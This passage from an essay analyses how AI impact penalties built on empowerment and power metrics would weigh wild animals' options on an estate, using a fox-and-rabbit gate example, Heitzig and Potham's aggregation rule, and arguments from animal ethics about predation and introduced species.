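When the weight $\alpha_2$ is very low, the first agent leaves with the key. The first agent loses 1 point by returning it and saves the second agent 90, so returning it becomes worthwhile once $\alpha_2$ exceeds 1/90, or about 0.011. When $\alpha_2$ exceeds 1, the first agent lets the second use the key first and waits for it, which moves 8 points from the first agent to the second and leaves the total unchanged. A tiny weight is therefore enough to bring about a favour that takes few points from the agent doing it, but in a constant-sum exchange, such as the one over who waits, which agent gains depends only on the weight.

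In another version, the second agent arrived after the first had left. As the weight rose, the first agent went from returning the key to leaving it by the entrance and carrying spare materials to the factory. The two agents' total reward was highest at a medium weight, because at higher weights the first agent's further sacrifices lost it at least as much reward as the second agent gained.

Giving each individual a separate weight can lead the agent to harm one individual to protect another. In a further test, two agents want to reach an exit, and the shortest path crosses a garden whose owner loses 20 points whenever somebody walks through. The acting agent gives itself and the other walker a weight of 1. It crosses the garden if the owner's weight is 0 and goes around it if the weight is 1. At a weight of 10, it builds a fence, which loses it 50 points and forces the other walker to go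 around too. The fence prevents one more crossing, so building it is worthwhile only if the owner's weight is somewhat above 50/20 = 2.5. On the estate, a heavy weight on ground-nesting birds could justify a fence that shuts out every badger. The paper also allows negative weights, for instance on a deer's option to eat a vegetable garden, so that a weight can be used to exclude an option.

A sum also doesn't guarantee any individual a minimum. In the paper's mail-room test, five other agents need a key, and the acting agent has to walk further to leave it where more of them can reach it. At a weight of 1, it left the key where two could reach it, at 5 where four could, and at 25 where all five could. The fifth agent got access only when its share of the sum outweighed the extra steps.

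These tests are small gridworlds in which the others follow fixed habits. They show what each formula rewards, but not how often such conflicts would occur. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version in 2022. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) presents the approach as a way of respecting diverse human values. It describes the others as human agents, although the 2021 paper had included waterways among them.

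### Looking only at the worst-off

The worst-off rule provides a floor, but it gives a tie in the gate example. With the gate open, the three rabbits are worst off at 1 bit each, and with it closed, only the fox is, also at 1 bit. The rule ignores how many animals are at the bottom. A common refinement breaks ties by comparing the second-worst-off, then the third, and so on. This favours closing the gate, since the second-lowest animal then has 2 bits instead of 1.

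A more serious problem is that some animal is always dying in any real meadow. The minimum is therefore 0 bits whatever the system does, so the system could confine every other animal without lowering the minimum.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues' version of this rule multiplies each individual's expected value by its caring coefficient before taking the minimum. That works in their gridworlds, where most rewards are negative, but it goes wrong with bits, which are positive. If the designer doubles the weight on the rabbits, their 1 bit behind an open gate becomes 2, and their 2 bits behind a closed gate become 4. The minimum is then 2 with the gate open and 1 with it closed, so the rule now favours the fox, because the larger weight makes the rabbits look better off. The designer can fix this by measuring how far each animal falls short of some level, for example 3 bits, so that the numbers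 are negative.

The "worst case" version takes the minimum over every value function with a probability above zero. In the doll test, the agent placed the doll to shorten the walk of whoever was furthest away. If this version were applied to land, a one-in-a-million chance that a lame rabbit lives in the meadow could determine the whole result.

### A rule derived from axioms

Heitzig and Potham look for a rule that protects the weakest without ignoring everyone else. Instead of choosing a formula, they list conditions that a good rule should meet and work out which formula meets them. Their rule combines what they call individual power. For each possible goal $g$, let $C_g$ be the probability that an individual would attain it if it tried, discounted for delay. Then

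$$I = \log_2 \sum_g C_g^{\,\zeta}$$

where $\zeta$ is greater than 1, and they suggest 2. A rabbit that can reach either of two places for certain has $\log_2(1+1) = 1$ bit, the same as its empowerment. Now suppose that the left path leads to the burrow or the hedge with equal probability, and the right path to the clover or the stream. Empowerment is still 1 bit, because the destination always reveals which path the rabbit took. In individual power, each of the four probabilities of 1/2 becomes 1/4 when squared, so the rabbit has $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits. Unreliable options count for less. The two measures agree in the gate example if the animals can reach all their places reliably.

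The first conditions on the combining rule are fairly mild. The total may depend on how much power each individual has, but not on who has it. It must rise whenever anyone's power rises. Individuals unaffected by a choice must not change how the rule ranks it. Together, these conditions require the rule to transform each individual's power with some function $f$, add the results, and transform the total. The signed sum still meets these conditions, with $f(x) = x$.

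Another condition is that a delay should not change the ranking of the possible states if it shrinks everyone's chance of attaining every goal by the same factor, so that everyone loses the same number of bits. Apart from constants, only three kinds of function meet this condition: a straight line, which gives the signed sum; a rising exponential, which favours those who already have the most; and $-2^{-\xi x}$, which levels off as power grows.

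Heitzig and Potham also require that adding an individual with unlimited power leaves the total unchanged. A straight line or a rising exponential would make the total infinite in that case, so only $-2^{-\xi x}$ remains. They list two conditions about fairness as well. Moving power from a stronger individual to a weaker one should raise the total, and some losses should be too large for any gain to an equally powerful individual to make up for. Their proof uses one of these to choose among the three functions, although the condition about unlimited power seems to be enough. A last condition, that one individual's power in two unrelated situations adds up, leads to

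$$P = -\log_2 \sum_i 2^{-\xi I_i}$$

Whether the rule suits animals depends largely on the condition about unlimited power, which requires the designer to treat further options for the best-off as almost worthless. Someone who thinks that doubling a fox's options matters as much as doubling a rabbit's would reject this condition and the two fairness conditions, which would make the signed sum possible again. Heitzig and Potham say that some of their conditions may seem extreme.

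With $\xi = 1$, each term is 1 divided by the number of things the individual can reliably do. The terms sum to 1/8 + 3 × 1/2 = 1.625 with the gate open and 1/2 + 3 × 1/4 = 1.25 with it closed. The negative base-2 logarithms of these sums are −0.70 and −0.32, so closing the gate raises $P$ by 0.38. A penalty on decreases in $P$ would therefore not penalize the system for closing the gate, but would penalize it for opening the gate again.

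The parameter $\xi$ sets how strongly the rule protects the least powerful, and the axioms do not fix its value. The ranking in this example is the same for every $\xi$ above zero, because the open gate's sum exceeds the closed gate's by $u(1-u)(2-u)$, where $u = 2^{-\xi}$, and this difference is always positive. With only one rabbit, the rule favours the open gate at every $\xi$.

An earlier version of the paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), gives some exchange rates for $\xi = 1$. If an individual with a large number $k$ of options loses one, another individual with $k$ options must gain at least two to make up for it, or one with $2k$ must gain at least five. The value of an extra option falls with the square of the number the individual already has, so an extra option matters about 16 times as much to a rabbit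 with two as to a fox with eight.

Heitzig and Potham also mention using their measure as a constraint, where the system may take an action only if long-term power does not decline. This is the closest they come to an impact penalty. They warn that such a constraint might be impossible to meet. On an estate, it probably would be impossible every autumn, when most animals' options shrink whatever the system does. Comparing the result of an action with the result of inaction, instead of with the present, would avoid this.

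### When somebody must lose the last bit

The 2025 paper sets $\xi = 1$ to protect what it calls a person's last binary choice. The 2026 paper generalises this in a corollary, which states that if $k \leq 2^{\xi} - 1$, no gains to $k$ others who have 1 bit each can make up for taking one individual from 1 bit to 0.

The proof starts from the $k+1$ individuals' initial contribution to the sum, $(k+1)2^{-\xi}$, which is at most 1 if $k$ is within the limit. Once one of them has 0 bits, it alone contributes $2^0 = 1$. The others still contribute a positive amount, however much they have gained, so the sum is now larger and $P$ is lower.

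With $\xi = 1$ the protection holds against gains to one other individual, with $\xi = 2$ against three, and with $\xi = 3$ against seven. Protecting one rabbit against gains to a thousand others would take a $\xi$ of about 10. Beyond the limit, fairly small gains to the others can outweigh a loss. If $\xi = 1$ and three rabbits have 1 bit each, the sum is 1.5. If one of them drops to 0 and the other two rise to 3 bits each, the sum falls to 1 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1.25, so the rule allows the exchange.

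The corollary also compares a loss with avoiding that loss, which may be impossible between predator and prey. Suppose a starving fox and a rabbit have 1 bit each, and the fox will die unless it eats the rabbit tonight. A dead animal has 0 bits, so one animal will end at 0 and the other will keep its 1 bit. Whichever dies, the sum rises from 1 to 1.5 and $P$ falls from 0 to −0.58. The corollary counts against both outcomes, and no value of $\xi$ can break the tie, because the rule is not allowed to depend on who has the power. The system still has a reason to look for an alternative, such as leaving a carcass for the fox.

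The tie breaks if the survivors differ. If a fed fox recovers to 3 bits, the sum is 1/8 + 1 = 1.125 when it eats the rabbit and 1 + 1/2 = 1.5 when it starves, so the rule favours the fox. But a fox needs more than one rabbit. With two rabbits, the sums are 1/8 + 2 = 2.125 and 1 + 2 × 1/2 = 2, and the rule lets the fox starve. In general, it does so once the number of rabbits exceeds $1 + u + u^2$. That threshold is close to 3 when $\xi$ is near zero, as under the signed sum, and falls towards 1 as $\xi$ grows. Stronger protection for the last bit is therefore worse for predators, which live by taking the last bits of many others. (This counts every eaten rabbit forever and leaves out the young that replace it.)

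In milder conflicts, animals can sometimes take turns, but whether the system allows this depends on the order of the calculation. Heitzig and Potham combine the individuals at each moment and then combine the moments. The closed gate has the better $P$ on any given night, so the system would keep it closed for good, and the fox would never get back into the meadow. An appendix describes the reverse order, which first works out each individual's power over its lifetime. With $\xi = 3$, the parameters for time and uncertainty set to 1, and every night counting equally, the best plan under this order is to leave the gate open about one night in five. Heitzig and Potham prefer the first order for practical reasons, including that it gives a measure of power at the present moment. The reverse order, which they note is more popular in welfare philosophy, seems a better fit for animals that can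 take turns.

### Comparing bits across species

All these rules assume that one bit means the same for a fox as for a rabbit. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues mention a similar problem, that different agents' rewards may be on very different scales. They suggest correcting for this with the caring coefficients but say suitable values may be hard to find.

Bits avoid part of this problem because they measure proportions. If the system's map divides each of the fox's places into ten, closing the gate takes the fox from 80 places to 20 instead of from 8 to 2, which is still a loss of 2 bits. The absolute, decrease-only and signed rules depend only on such changes, so they give the same results on either map. The other two rules depend on how many bits each animal has. If the map divides each of the rabbits' places into four, perhaps because the designer knows more about rabbits, each rabbit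 has 3 bits with the gate open and 4 with it closed. Heitzig and Potham's sum becomes 0.5 for the open gate and 0.69 for the closed one, so their rule and the worst-off rule now both favour opening the gate, although only the map has changed.

Differences in senses have the same effect as differences in the map. Empowerment counts only differences the animal can perceive, and a fox may be able to tell apart by scent a hundred spots in a wood that look alike to a pigeon. The time span the calculation covers also matters, since a snail can reach almost nothing in a minute but a fair part of a flower bed in a week.

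Bodies also differ in how many actions they have that change nothing important. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example with people. In one setting, a person can flip any of seven switches, or none, at each of three steps. This gives $3\log_2 8 = 9$ bits of empowerment, although no switch helps with any of the person's four goals. In the other setting, the person can attain all four goals but has 3.70 bits of empowerment. A caged songbird that can choose any of eight phrases to sing, three times in a row, also has 9 bits, three times as many as the fox with the gate open.

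The bird's songs would count toward its individual power only if singing them were among its goals, and someone has to list those goals. In the 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham make attainment comparable between people by treating each goal as an event with a probability between 0 and 1, but the number of goals listed can still differ. In the 2026 paper, they warn that a list may include many more variations of some goals than of others, and suggest treating every possible state as a goal. This would remove the need for a list but require the map again. Among animals, the most studied species would probably have the longest lists.

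An individual that can attain none of its listed goals also poses a problem. Heitzig and Potham prevent this by requiring the goals to cover every state, so a dead rabbit attains the state it is in and has 0 bits of power. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues drop that requirement, so an individual's power can be minus infinity, and one such individual would outweigh all the others together in the combining rule.

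Some animals have few options by nature. A healthy snail with 1 bit contributes 1/2 to the sum when $\xi = 1$, four times as much as a fox with 3 bits. Doubling the snail's options would make up for cutting the fox's from eight to three. On land with thousands of snails, the system would work mainly for the snails under this rule, even though they lack nothing that a snail could use.

Normalising each animal to its own maximum is meant to correct this. The designer can divide an animal's bits by the most it could have, or subtract that maximum from them. Subtracting measures the share of its possible options that the animal still has. If the fox's maximum is 3 bits and a rabbit's is 2, normalising gives the following preferences.

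| Rule | Raw bits | Divided by own maximum | Own maximum subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed sum | Closed (+1) | Closed (+0.83) | Closed (+1) |
| Worst-off | Tie (1 and 1) | Open (0.5 against 0.33) | Open (−1 against −2) |
| Heitzig and Potham's rule, $\xi = 1$ | Closed (−0.32 against −0.70) | Closed (−1.20 against −1.39) | Tie (−2.81 and −2.81) |

Division gives every animal the same range, from 0 to 1, so a beetle's whole range of options counts as much as a fox's. It also undermines the derivation of Heitzig and Potham's formula, because a common delay can then change the ranking. The delay takes the same number of bits from every animal, but division makes that loss larger for animals with a low maximum. Subtraction prevents this and also cancels differences in the map, but the choice between fox and rabbits then depends on $\xi$. The rule favours the closed gate when $\xi$ is below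 1 and the open gate when it is above 1, because under strong protection (high $\xi$) the fox's fall to a quarter of its options outweighs the rabbits' restriction to half of theirs.

Both methods need a maximum, and choosing that maximum is much like choosing a baseline. It could be the most options the animal could have on this estate, the most it could have anywhere, or the most that a healthy member of its species could have. If the designer takes the estate as it stands, a fox that has spent its whole life in a small walled wood may already be at its maximum.

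## Whether options to kill or displace should count

Dividing the fox's bits by its own maximum changes their weight but still counts all of them, including those the fox can use only by killing rabbits. A designer might want to exclude such options before applying any combining rule. The same filter could exclude options to displace a competitor, such as a grey squirrel's access to food that a red squirrel needs.

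The proposal has a precedent in utilitarianism. In one common form of utilitarianism, the best action is the one that most satisfies everyone's preferences taken together. A plain sum counts a sadist's wish to hurt someone like any other wish. The economist John Harsanyi, in an essay included in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond*, argued for leaving antisocial preferences such as sadism and envy out of the sum. Goodin (2010), in *Laundering preferences*, points out that the amount of utility alone doesn't show whether it comes from feeding a starving person or from indulging sadism. Laundering means removing preferences like sadism before adding up the rest.

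In Goodin's example the meal and the cruelty are separate, so a filter can keep one and remove the other. A hungry fox gets its meal by killing, so a filter can't separate the two. The fox also isn't a moral agent, because it can't judge its own conduct and change it. Harsanyi's *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* distinguishes actual preferences from informed ones, which are roughly those a person would have if they knew the relevant facts. Counting only informed preferences wouldn't remove the hunt either, because a fox that knew the relevant facts would still need to eat rabbits.

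### What the filter does to a fox

Give each outcome $y$ a weight $w_y$ between 0 and 1, and write $Y_i(s)$ for the outcomes that animal $i$ can reliably reach from state $s$. The animal's filtered options are

$$O_i(s) = \log_2 \sum_{y \in Y_i(s)} w_y$$

If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary number of bits. Suppose that two of the fox's eight places are in the wood, where it can rest or drink, and six are in the meadow, where it can catch a rabbit. At full weight, the fox has 3 bits with the gate open and 1 with it closed. If the meadow places have a weight of 0, it has 1 bit either way. Under a decrease-only penalty, closing the gate then causes a deviation of 0, while opening it still causes a deviation of 3 because of the rabbits. The system would close the gate for any reward, however small. If the meadow places have a weight of one half, the fox has $\log_2 5 = 2.32$ bits with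 the gate open, so it loses 1.32 when the gate closes.

Now suppose these rabbits are the fox's only food, and the fox will starve before the season ends if the gate stays closed. The result over a season depends on what the designer excludes. If the designer excludes only the kills themselves, the fox's harmless outcomes still count, and it needs rabbits to live long enough to reach them. If the designer excludes every plan that includes a kill, the fox starves in the calculation whether the gate is open or closed.

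| What the designer strikes out | Fox's loss over the next minute | Fox's loss over a season |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 bits (from 3 to 1) | 3 bits (from 3 to 0) |
| Kills, as outcomes | 0 bits (1 either way) | 1 bit (from 1 to 0) |
| Every plan that includes a kill | 0 bits (1 either way) | 0 bits (0 either way) |

The strictest filter leaves the fox with no protection from starvation. Excluding only the kills and looking a season ahead seems more defensible because it treats hunting as a means to the rest of the fox's life. Even then, the penalty omits two thirds of the fox's loss.

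The filter is also partly redundant, because the signed sum already includes the rabbits' losses. Opening the gate scores 2 − 3 = −1 without any filter. Filtering changes the verdict only if the predators' gains exceed their prey's losses. With two foxes and three rabbits, opening the gate scores +1 without the filter and −3 with it. This corresponds to the case that troubles utilitarians, in which the combined pleasure of many sadists outweighs one victim's suffering. But predators are usually much rarer than their prey, so this should seldom happen on an estate.

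A filter on displacement would remove much more. If rabbits and hares need exactly the same food, a rabbit can't eat without leaving less for hares, so the filter would remove the option to eat. The designer would have to set a threshold for acceptable displacement, and most cases would depend on that threshold.

### Exercising a predatory nature without killing

In her capabilities approach, Martha Nussbaum judges a life by what an individual is actually able to do and be, which is close to what an option-based penalty measures. In *The Moral Status of Animals* (2006), she extends the approach to animals and argues that each should have the chance to flourish as the kind of creature it is. She does not treat nature as a source of ethical norms or every natural ability as valuable, and she leaves the human capacity for cruelty off her list of capabilities.

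She argues that a tiger's hunting has no intrinsic ethical value when described as a capability to kill small animals, but may well have value when described as a capability to exercise its predatory nature and avoid the pain of frustration, if that pain is considerable. Her example is the Bronx Zoo, which gave its tiger a large ball on a rope that simulated the weight and resistance of a gazelle, and the tiger seemed satisfied.

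Mandle (2006), in *Nussbaum on the Animals*, asks why the capability to kill should lack value for anyone but the victims. He also asks how we could tell whether the ball is a worthy substitute for prey or an insult to the tiger's dignity. If we judge by the tiger's apparent satisfaction, the answer seems to depend only on the pain of frustration, not on dignity. His objection applies to the penalty too, since a count of reachable outcomes does not measure satisfaction.

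A little evidence suggests that substitutes help. Ruskell, Meiers and colleagues (2015) found in *Effect of bungee‐carcass enrichment on behavior and fecal glucocorticoid metabolites* that tigers and cougars in an American zoo paced less when keepers fed them part of a carcass on a bungee cord. The study was small, and the cats got meat as well as something to pull against, so it doesn't show that a ball alone would be enough. In a later essay in The New York Review of Books, Nussbaum objects that feeding zoo leopards ordinary meat moves the suffering from the hunt to a factory farm, and she would prefer lab-grown meat.

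In the penalty, her distinction gives the kill a weight of 0 but keeps the chase and the meal at 1. Closing the gate still takes 2 bits from the fox unless the system provides substitutes. If it set up six moving lures in the wood, each with laboratory-grown meat, the fox would again have eight outcomes and its loss would be zero. The system would then close the gate and feed the fox. Nussbaum's theory covers only sentient animals, so it does not treat killing insects as an injustice, and the fox's option to eat beetles would also keep its full weight.

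Nussbaum recommends substitutes wherever predators live under direct human support and control, which may not describe a fox on an estate. In her later essay, she warns that interfering with predation on a large scale would very likely cause disaster, and that substitutes would require separate enclosures like those of an old-fashioned zoo. But she cautiously defends smaller measures, including a fenced bird sanctuary near Wellington, New Zealand, that keeps out cats and rats. A closed gate resembles that fence and has the drawback she concedes, that the excluded predators may kill other small animals outside.

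### Whether predation is worth ending

McMahan (2010), in *The Meat Eaters*, concludes that there is reason to want all carnivorous species to become extinct, provided this would not do more harm than it prevented. His premise is that suffering is bad for whoever experiences it, whatever the cause, so anyone who can prevent it has a reason to do so, although a weaker one than the reason not to cause it. *The Moral Problem of Predation* adds that predation deprives its victims of the good experiences they would have had, so making the kills painless would not be enough. McMahan proposes ending predation gradually, either by sterilising predators or by making genetic changes, not yet possible, that would turn their descendants into herbivores.

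The most common objection to ending predation is that the prey would multiply and starve. In the capped model of foxes and rabbits, with 5 foxes and 50 rabbits, the foxes kill 25 rabbits a year and crowding removes another 25. Without foxes, there are 100 rabbits and crowding removes 100 a year. If crowding works through hunger, ending predation doubles the yearly deaths from these two causes, and all of those deaths are slow.

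McMahan accepts that this is a strong objection to almost any attempt at present. But he expects ecology to advance, and suggests that people could eventually control herbivore numbers by painless, selective sterilisation, so that fewer are born instead of more dying. Replying to critics on the National Humanities Center website (2010), he stressed that his argument was conditional. Some critics doubted that it could ever apply, while others wanted to start eliminating predators immediately, and he said he lacked the empirical knowledge to judge between them.

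Others object to the aim itself. Nussbaum thinks that engineering predation out of existence would fail to respect the predators, who are not to blame for their tendencies. Some people hold that each species has a value of its own, which its extinction would destroy. McMahan answers that biologists have no agreed criterion for separating species, and he sees no reason why donkeys as a group should have a special value that mules lack.

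McMahan's argument fits awkwardly into an option-based penalty, because a rabbit that dies quickly and one that starves for a month both end at 0 bits. The designer could give the fox's kills a weight of 0 and add a separate term for suffering. The system would then close the gate only if it could forecast what would happen to the rabbits. With present ecological models, it should leave the gate alone under McMahan's condition. With a much better model, it might close the gate, control the rabbits' births, and keep the fox comfortable but prevent it from having cubs.

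### Leaving wild communities to themselves

In *Zoopolis* (2011), Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka treat wild animals as sovereign communities, somewhat like nations, with a right to their territory and to run their own lives. They argue that wild animals are generally competent to deal with the challenges they face, including hunger and predators. Ending predation would require permanent human management, which would destroy the independence the theory is meant to protect. They allow limited help, such as rescuing an individual, if it leaves the community's independence intact.

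In her later essay, Nussbaum argues against leaving the wild alone. She denies that any land is still outside human control. Governments set the boundaries of African reserves, fight poachers there and spray for tsetse flies, and the oceans are full of human noise and plastic. She considers anyone who controls a habitat and watches its animals starve a callous steward. She accepts ignorance and respect for animals' choices as reasons for caution, but not as decisive ones, because people can learn what animals need. A defender of Donaldson and Kymlicka could answer that keeping poachers out of a reserve is different from managing predation inside it. The harm she describes also gives humans a reason to stop causing it, which respecting wild animals' sovereignty requires anyway.

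This position needs no filter on the fox's options, so hunting keeps its full weight. The designer would instead filter by cause, counting what humans and their machines do to the animals and ignoring what the animals do to each other. An inaction baseline comes close to this. The absolute-change rule also suits the position, since large-scale help would undermine the animals' independence too. The system would therefore leave an open gate open. If somebody has already closed it, the theory seems to favour opening it, because it is a human barrier in the fox's territory, but the absolute-change rule would count that as a deviation of 5. To avoid this, the designer would have to choose a baseline from before people built the gate.

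### A helper that protects one side

Some experiments with simulated agents have also had to settle how much a pursuer's options should count. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, trained a helper to increase the choices of another agent, the leader, without knowing the leader's goal. They measured choice in three ways, all based on how the leader actually behaves:

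- Discrete choice is the number of different states the leader might be in after $n$ steps.
- Entropic choice is an observer's uncertainty, in bits, about which of those states it will be in.
- Immediate choice is the uncertainty about the leader's next action alone, which is much easier to compute.

In their first test, the leader wanted an apple behind a door that stayed open only while the helper stood on a switch. The helper learned to hold the door open only when it looked far enough ahead and gave enough weight to the future. In a second layout, the apple lay at the closed end of a corridor. If the helper looked only one step ahead but gave later steps a high weight, it stood in the entrance and kept the leader out, because the leader would have had few options inside.

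A rabbit's burrow is also a dead end, so with those settings, a system that maximised the rabbits' choice might block their burrows to keep them in the open field, where the fox hunts. Looking further ahead prevented the failure in Franzmeyer and colleagues' test. An earlier method, which tries to maximise the leader's empowerment, was harder to tune. Across look-ahead periods of 1 to 12 steps, its helper both opened the door and left the corridor clear only at 2 steps.

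The larger tests used immediate choice. In a foraging game, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it, and a helper rewarded only for the leader's immediate choice did about as well as one rewarded for the apples. In a game of tag, three pursuers had learned to hunt the leader together, and the leader had learned to flee. Franzmeyer and colleagues then reduced the leader's top speed to 70%, halved the speed of two pursuers and added three helpers that neither side could see. The helpers' reward was the leader's immediate choice, minus a small penalty for leaving the arena.

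The helpers learned to cut across the pursuers' paths. The pursuers caught the leader less often than when there were no helpers, when the helpers moved at random, or when the helpers shared the leader's own reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest that the choice measure worked better than the shared reward because it gives the helpers feedback at every step, while a shared reward gives them little until a pursuer catches the leader.

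Before training the helpers, they checked whether immediate choice was higher when the leader was doing well. Choice is given here as a percentage of its maximum.

| Game | Leader's choice when doing badly | Leader's choice when doing well | Leader's reward when doing badly | Leader's reward when doing well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 19.1% | 55.3% | 4.0% of maximum | 94.3% of maximum |
| Tag | 26.9% | 56.7% | −7.55 | −2.11 |

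These figures compare only two situations in each game, so they don't show that choice follows reward in general. For land, it matters more that the designers decided in advance whose choice would count. They gave the leader a weight of 1 and the pursuers a weight of 0, which excludes all of a predator's options, not just its options to kill. If they had made a pursuer the leader, the same formula would have rewarded the helpers for keeping its paths clear. The pursuers also lost only reward when they failed, whereas a fox that catches nothing all winter dies.

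In another test, the helper did serve two agents at once, distributing one unit of each of three resources between them at each step. One agent wanted the first or second resource, and the other wanted the second or third. When the helper maximised choice, the agents failed to get what they wanted about 8% of the time, the same rate as with a helper trained on their actual wants. The rate was 34% when resources were distributed at random. Sharing was fairly easy in this game because neither agent ate the other.

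### When panic looks like choice

Immediate choice rises when an animal's next move is harder to predict, whatever the cause, so a system that maximised this measure would have a reason to keep startling rabbits. Suppose a rabbit can step in four directions or stay where it is. A grazing rabbit stays put 80% of the time and steps in each direction 5% of the time, which gives 1.12 bits. A panicked rabbit always bolts, with equal probability in each direction, which gives 2 bits. The maximum is $\log_2 5 = 2.32$ bits, so the grazing rabbit scores 48% of the maximum and the panicked one 86%.

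This didn't happen in the game of tag, where the leader's choice was low when the pursuers were close and high when it had several ways to escape. The leader had learned to flee towards the best exit, so danger made it more predictable. Many real animals become less predictable in danger, as when a hare zigzags to throw off a dog. A high value could therefore indicate safety in one species and danger in another.

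Effective empowerment has the same fault in this example, since it depends on what the rabbit actually does. Ordinary empowerment doesn't, because it takes the maximum over everything the rabbit could do, and both rabbits score 2.32 bits. But Franzmeyer and colleagues point out that estimating another agent's empowerment requires knowing its possible actions and having a simulator of its world, while their measures need only observations. Nobody has a simulator of a rabbit, but a camera on an estate could supply the observations.

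Entropic choice also wrongly counts randomness in the environment as choice. It exceeds effective empowerment by $H(S|A)$, the uncertainty about where the animal ends up that remains once its actions are known. Wind that blows a moth about at random therefore increases the moth's entropic choice, even though the moth has no control over where it lands.

### Discounting an introduced animal's options

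A filter on kills depends on what an animal does. Some conservationists would also consider where its species came from, and give an introduced animal a lower weight $w_i$ whatever it does. Kopnina, Gray and colleagues (2022) review the dispute in *Uniting Ecocentric and Animal Ethics* and trace it partly to an older disagreement over whether ethics should put individuals or ecosystems first.

Conservationists argue that a native species can't return once it is extinct, while an introduced one usually has a secure population elsewhere. According to Kopnina and colleagues, Callen and colleagues argued in 2020 that focusing on individuals is unscientific and that protecting introduced animals can lead to the extinction of native species. Much of the evidence comes from Australia, where rabbits and goats strip native vegetation and cane toads threaten populations of quolls and goannas, which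 are native predators. New Zealand's birds are especially vulnerable because they evolved without the cats and rats that now hunt them. On Macquarie Island, grey petrels returned to breed as the last cats were dying. This evidence shows serious harm to native species, though the Australian examples mostly concern local populations rather than whole species.

Supporters of compassionate conservation, a movement that gives moral weight to each individual wild animal, reply that an animal, such as a goat born in the Australian desert, is not to blame for its origin. Wallach and colleagues answered Callen and colleagues by arguing that people normally justify controlling troublesome species by appealing to human interests. The strongest evidence for this in Kopnina and colleagues' review is the treatment of livestock. Campaigns in Australia have killed millions of introduced animals, but people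 rarely count the world's billions of cattle and other domestic animals as invasive, even as pasture expands into wild habitat. This shows that people apply the label unevenly, though goats and cane toads may still cause harm.

Some members of the movement reject all killing and also oppose fences and contraception for wild animals, which would rule out both the closed gate and McMahan's sterilisation. Others would allow killing in some cases. Kopnina and colleagues think most of these choices arise because humans take up too much space, and would rather reduce human demands than rank the animals. The landowner would then mow less and leave more of the meadow to both sides.

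The effect of a discount depends on the combining rule. In the squirrel example, removing the greys leaves the reds with 18 bits after ten years instead of 4, and the greys with 0 instead of 20. Under the signed sum, removal is worthwhile if $14 > 20w$, where $w$ is the weight on the greys, so $w$ must be below 0.7. Under a decrease-only penalty with an inaction baseline, the deviation is $20w$, so a discount reduces the penalty for removal but never gives the system a reason to do it.

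In the gate example, the system's choice can depend on the country. Foxes and rabbits are both native to Spain, and people introduced both to Australia. In Britain, foxes are native, but people introduced rabbits centuries ago. If introduced animals have a weight of $w$, closing the gate scores $-2 + 3 = 1$ in Spain, $w$ in Australia and $-2 + 3w$ in Britain. With $w = 0.5$, the system would close the gate in Spain and Australia but leave it open in Britain, although the animals gain and lose the same options in all three countries.

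A British landowner might reasonably object that rabbits have been in Britain long enough to belong there. Kopnina and colleagues mention that some introduced species become naturalised, as St John's wort has in Australia, where it no longer invades new areas. An introduced species' weight would then have to rise over time, and someone would have to decide how quickly. It can also be unclear whether a species counts as introduced, as with the barred owl.

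A low weight also applies to everything the system does, including work that has nothing to do with conservation. If grey squirrels have a weight of 0, the system can destroy their nests without penalty to save a minute's work, even where no red squirrel lives within a hundred miles. The conservationist argument concerns what happens to the native species, so it is a better reason to raise the penalty for driving red squirrels towards extinction than to lower the penalty for harming a grey. The compassionate conservationists' point about blame does not count against raising that penalty, because doing so leaves the grey squirrel's weight at 1.

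## Counting individuals when populations grow and shrink

A penalty for driving red squirrels towards extinction applies to a species, while the grey squirrel's weight of 1 applies to a single animal. The general formula can sum over species or individual animals, and in the gate example this choice reverses the result.

| What the designer adds up | Gate open | Gate closed | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
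| Bits of each individual | 3 + 3 × 1 = 6 | 1 + 3 × 2 = 7 | Closed |
| Average bits of each species | 3 + 1 = 4 | 1 + 2 = 3 | Open |

Heitzig and Potham's rule also reverses its ranking. With $\xi = 1$, it favours the closed gate when combining the four animals (−0.32 against −0.70) but the open gate when combining the two species averages (0.68 against 0.42).

Adding up individuals assumes that every animal matters for its own sake, whatever its kind, so an abundant species outweighs a rare one. If we add up species averages instead, every species matters equally, and each member of a species with $n$ members has a weight of $1/n$. For example, if two rare toads share a pond with 2,000 common frogs, taking 1 bit from both toads counts as much as taking 1 bit from every frog. Averaging by species therefore protects rare species strongly, which is what many conservationists want.

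But an average does not measure population size. If the system kills two of the three rabbits, the survivor still has 1 bit with the gate open, so the rabbits' average stays at 1. The penalty registers a loss only when the last rabbit dies, and only if the designer has decided that an empty species scores 0. The result also depends on how biologists classify the animals. If they placed one of the three rabbits in a separate species, the totals would be 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 with the gate open and 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 with it closed. McMahan remarks that biologists have no agreed criterion for separating species, which is a practical problem for using species as the unit.

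A designer could compromise by giving each animal a weight of $1/n^k$, with $k$ between 0 (counting individuals) and 1 (averaging over each species). Closing the gate then scores $-2 + 3^{1-k}$, which is positive only if $k$ is below about 0.37. The example gives no basis for choosing $k$.

### Four rabbits or eight

So far, each comparison has had the same animals on both sides. But many things a land manager does, such as feeding, mowing or draining, also change the number of animals. We might then have to compare four rabbits that have 2 bits each with eight rabbits that also have 2 bits each.

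| Score | Four rabbits | Eight rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 8 | 16 |
| Average | 2 | 2 |
| Heitzig and Potham's $P$, $\xi = 1$ | 0 | −1 |

The total doubles, the average stays the same and $P$ falls. To see why, put $N$ individuals with $I$ bits each into Heitzig and Potham's formula. Each contributes $2^{-\xi I}$ to the sum, so

$$P = -\log_2\left(N \cdot 2^{-\xi I}\right) = \xi I - \log_2 N$$

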